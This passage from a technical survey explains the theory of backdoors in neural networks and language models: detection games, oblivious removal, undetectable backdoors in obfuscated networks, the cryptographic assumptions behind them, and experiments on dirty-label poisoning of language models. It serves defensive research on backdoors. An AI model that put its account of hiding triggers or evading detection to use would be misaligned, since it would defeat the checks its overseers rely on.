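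These numbers have little bearing on real photographs or text. Nearly all possible images are random noise and nearly all possible documents are gibberish, and the theorem requires a detector to work even if the clean data look like that. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can work in specific settings, and they prove that it is possible if the number of possible examples is small enough. Like Khaddaj and colleagues, they conclude that a detector has to assume something about the data or the attacker.

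### Catching the trigger in use

All of these defenders inspect a model or its data before the attacker has used the backdoor. A defender who waits for a suspicious input has more to work with. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this defender through a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function f from an agreed class of functions.
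2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

The defender also gets a full description of the function. The trigger must be random, because an attacker who knew it before choosing both functions could make the clean and backdoored cases look the same.

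With unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on the class's VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. The defender almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1/d, and not otherwise. To win, the defender labels m random inputs with the suspect function, learns a new function from those labels alone, and compares the two functions on the suspect input. If m is about 1/(5ε), the sample usually contains no input that activates the backdoor, so the new function doesn't learn it. The defender repeats this many times and takes a majority vote.

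The defender's error rate is then at most about 3d/m. If d is 100 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, m is 200,000 and the error rate is at most about 0.15%. A large network is far more flexible. If d is 7 billion, about the number of parameters in a small language model, the bound guarantees an error rate below 10% only if the backdoor affects no more than about one input in a trillion. Each vote would then take more than 200 billion labeled inputs.

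The general strategy is also far too slow to run. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defense exists whenever the class can be learned efficiently, and that defense is sometimes easier than learning. For example, a decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and ends at a leaf with the answer. If inputs are uniformly random, a backdoor that affects very few of them has to involve a leaf many questions deep, and random inputs seldom reach such leaves. The defender therefore only has to check how deep a leaf the suspect input reaches.

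Efficient defense is impossible for programs in general if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two equally long programs that always give the same outputs. Using both, an attacker can change a program's answer on a random trigger, and no efficient defender can tell whether the program was changed noticeably better than by guessing, even when given the scrambled code and the trigger. Christiano and colleagues consider it unlikely that ordinary training would produce such a program.

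### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some defenders can remove backdoors without detecting them. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

Suppose the correct answer is a linear function of a number x, here 3x + 2, and the defender knows that it is linear but not which line it is. The suspect model is accurate except at x = 4, where the attacker has made it output 100 instead of 14. To find the correct answer at 4, the defender queries the model at two random points, say 1 and 9. The model outputs 5 and 29, and the line through (1, 5) and (9, 29) gives 14 at x = 4. The attacker can't have corrupted most points without ruining the model's accuracy, which the defender can check. A random point may occasionally be corrupted, so the defender repeats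 the procedure and takes the median.

Their theorem extends this to inputs with n variables, spread evenly over a bounded convex region. The number of queries to the model doesn't depend on n, and the defender needs no labeled examples, whereas learning the function from scratch would take at least about n of them. But to guarantee an answer within δ of the right one, the model must be within δ/(20n) on most inputs, which is 0.0005 for 100 variables and δ = 1. The attacker can still shift the answer within the permitted error, although a second version of the theorem prevents any consistent bias if the errors in the true labels are harmless random noise.

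Another theorem covers functions with yes-or-no inputs whose output is largely determined by a limited number of simple patterns, such as small decision trees. The defender uses the suspect model only to identify which patterns matter, then estimates their weights from fresh labeled data. This produces a complete new model that is almost independent of how the attacker built the old one. The new model would keep no trace of the backdoor, whereas the purified image networks that Min and colleagues tested kept enough of their backdoors to relearn them quickly.

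It can be possible to remove a backdoor that can't be detected, because removal doesn't require telling a clean model from a backdoored one. A detector has to tell them apart, which it can't do if no efficient test separates them. A removal method can treat both models the same way, as long as the correct answer for one input can be worked out from the answers for others. Comparing the cleaned model with the original wouldn't necessarily expose the backdoor, since the differences that would reveal it are on triggered inputs, which the defender doesn't have.

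The 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues included a simpler removal method, which averages the model's outputs over random points close to the input. It works if the true labels vary smoothly and the trigger changes the input by less than the averaging distance. An attacker who knows that distance can use a larger change, or corrupt the model's outputs everywhere near a chosen input. The 2024 method resists these attacks because it queries the model across the entire range of inputs.

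All these guarantees depend on the structure of the true labels, which the attacker doesn't control, so the defender needn't trust the model. But the defender has to know that the labels have that structure. For photographs and conversations, nobody has a formula that computes the right answer for one input from the answers for a few random others.

The two sets of positive results also restrict the attacker differently. In Christiano's game, the attacker chooses the task but the trigger is chosen at random, whereas in the removal theorems the attacker may choose the trigger but not the task.

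### Language models and the cryptographic assumptions

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) proved that backdoors can be undetectable even to someone who sees the architecture and weights, in a far wider range of networks than those with one hidden layer. Their theorem covers any training method if the developer obfuscates the finished network before releasing it, as a company might do to protect trade secrets. A backdoored network can then be indistinguishable from an honest one to every efficient test. People who see triggered inputs also can't make new ones.

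The extension to language models also assumes a reliable way to hide a secret message in an ordinary-looking prompt. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical and leave open whether outsiders could copy such triggers. The theorem also compares the backdoored model with an honest model that has itself been obfuscated, so it doesn't cover open-weight language models released without obfuscation.

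The table lists what each cryptographic result assumes.

| Result | Defender has | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022 | Queries only | Any classifier | One-way functions |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022 | Weights and training data | One hidden layer of random cosine units | Hard lattice problems |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022 | Weights and training data | One hidden layer of random ReLU units | Hardness of finding a faint, sparse pattern |
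| Christiano and colleagues | Full description and the suspect input | Programs in general | One-way functions and obfuscation |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Architecture and weights | Networks obfuscated before release | One-way functions and obfuscation |

Nobody has proved any of these assumptions, and the main ones were still conjectures in the second half of 2026. A proof that one-way functions exist would also show that P and NP are different, which would settle one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (September 2026) describes the problem behind the cosine backdoor as conjectured to be hard. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (July 2026) reports that researchers believe obfuscation exists but that known methods are far from practical.

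A faster algorithm for one of these problems wouldn't necessarily overturn a theorem, because the theorems only rule out efficient tests. If the algorithm were still not efficient, the theorems would hold, although an attacker would need longer keys. The July paper goes further and constructs backdoors that no test can detect, even with full access to the weights and unlimited computing power, so they would remain undetectable if the cryptographic assumptions turned out to be false.

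### From the theorems to ordinary poisoning

The cryptographic theorems show that some backdoor exists that defeats every efficient test, but not that a typical backdoor is undetectable. The attacker in these theorems designs the function, the weights or the random numbers to evade detection, while an attacker who slips documents into a training set designs none of them. Activation clustering and Anthropic's probes found ordinary backdoors, which is consistent with the theorems. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues suggested that backdoors made by poisoning would probably not be undetectable in their sense, because spectral filters had caught such attacks. Later that year, Qi and colleagues got past those filters with poisoned data alone, but evading a few known filters is a much weaker result than evading every efficient test.

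Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that poisoning can't provide one kind of cryptographic protection for the rule that decides which inputs count as triggers. The theorem applies when the rule affects training only through the labels of the poisoned examples, as in dirty-label poisoning. The model then has to learn the rule from those examples. A defender with equally many labeled examples from the same distribution, some triggered and some not, can run the same training and learn the rule just as well. An attacker therefore can't make the rule too hard for this defender to learn without also making it too hard for the model.

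Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. In the easy version, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models recognized new triggers with 86–94% accuracy and the defender's with 85–93%. In the hard version, a list was a trigger if the sum of its 16 numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The attacker's models fitted 82–87% of their training examples, but on new examples both the attacker's and the defender's models did no better than chance.

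The same was true of backdoors from the literature. With the sentence-structure trigger from *Hidden Killer*, the attacker's accuracy was 86% and the defender's was 84%. With a writing-style trigger, they were 79% and 80%.

This result covers reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting that a model has a backdoor. Its main condition is that the defender already has representative triggered inputs, which most defenders lack. Kaneko tried to obtain them with PICCOLO, the trigger search for text classifiers, when the trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear in the prompt. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. With ten, most runs failed to reconstruct the rule even from 10,000 examples. Kaneko also gave the search the exact text that the backdoored model would write, which few defenders would know.
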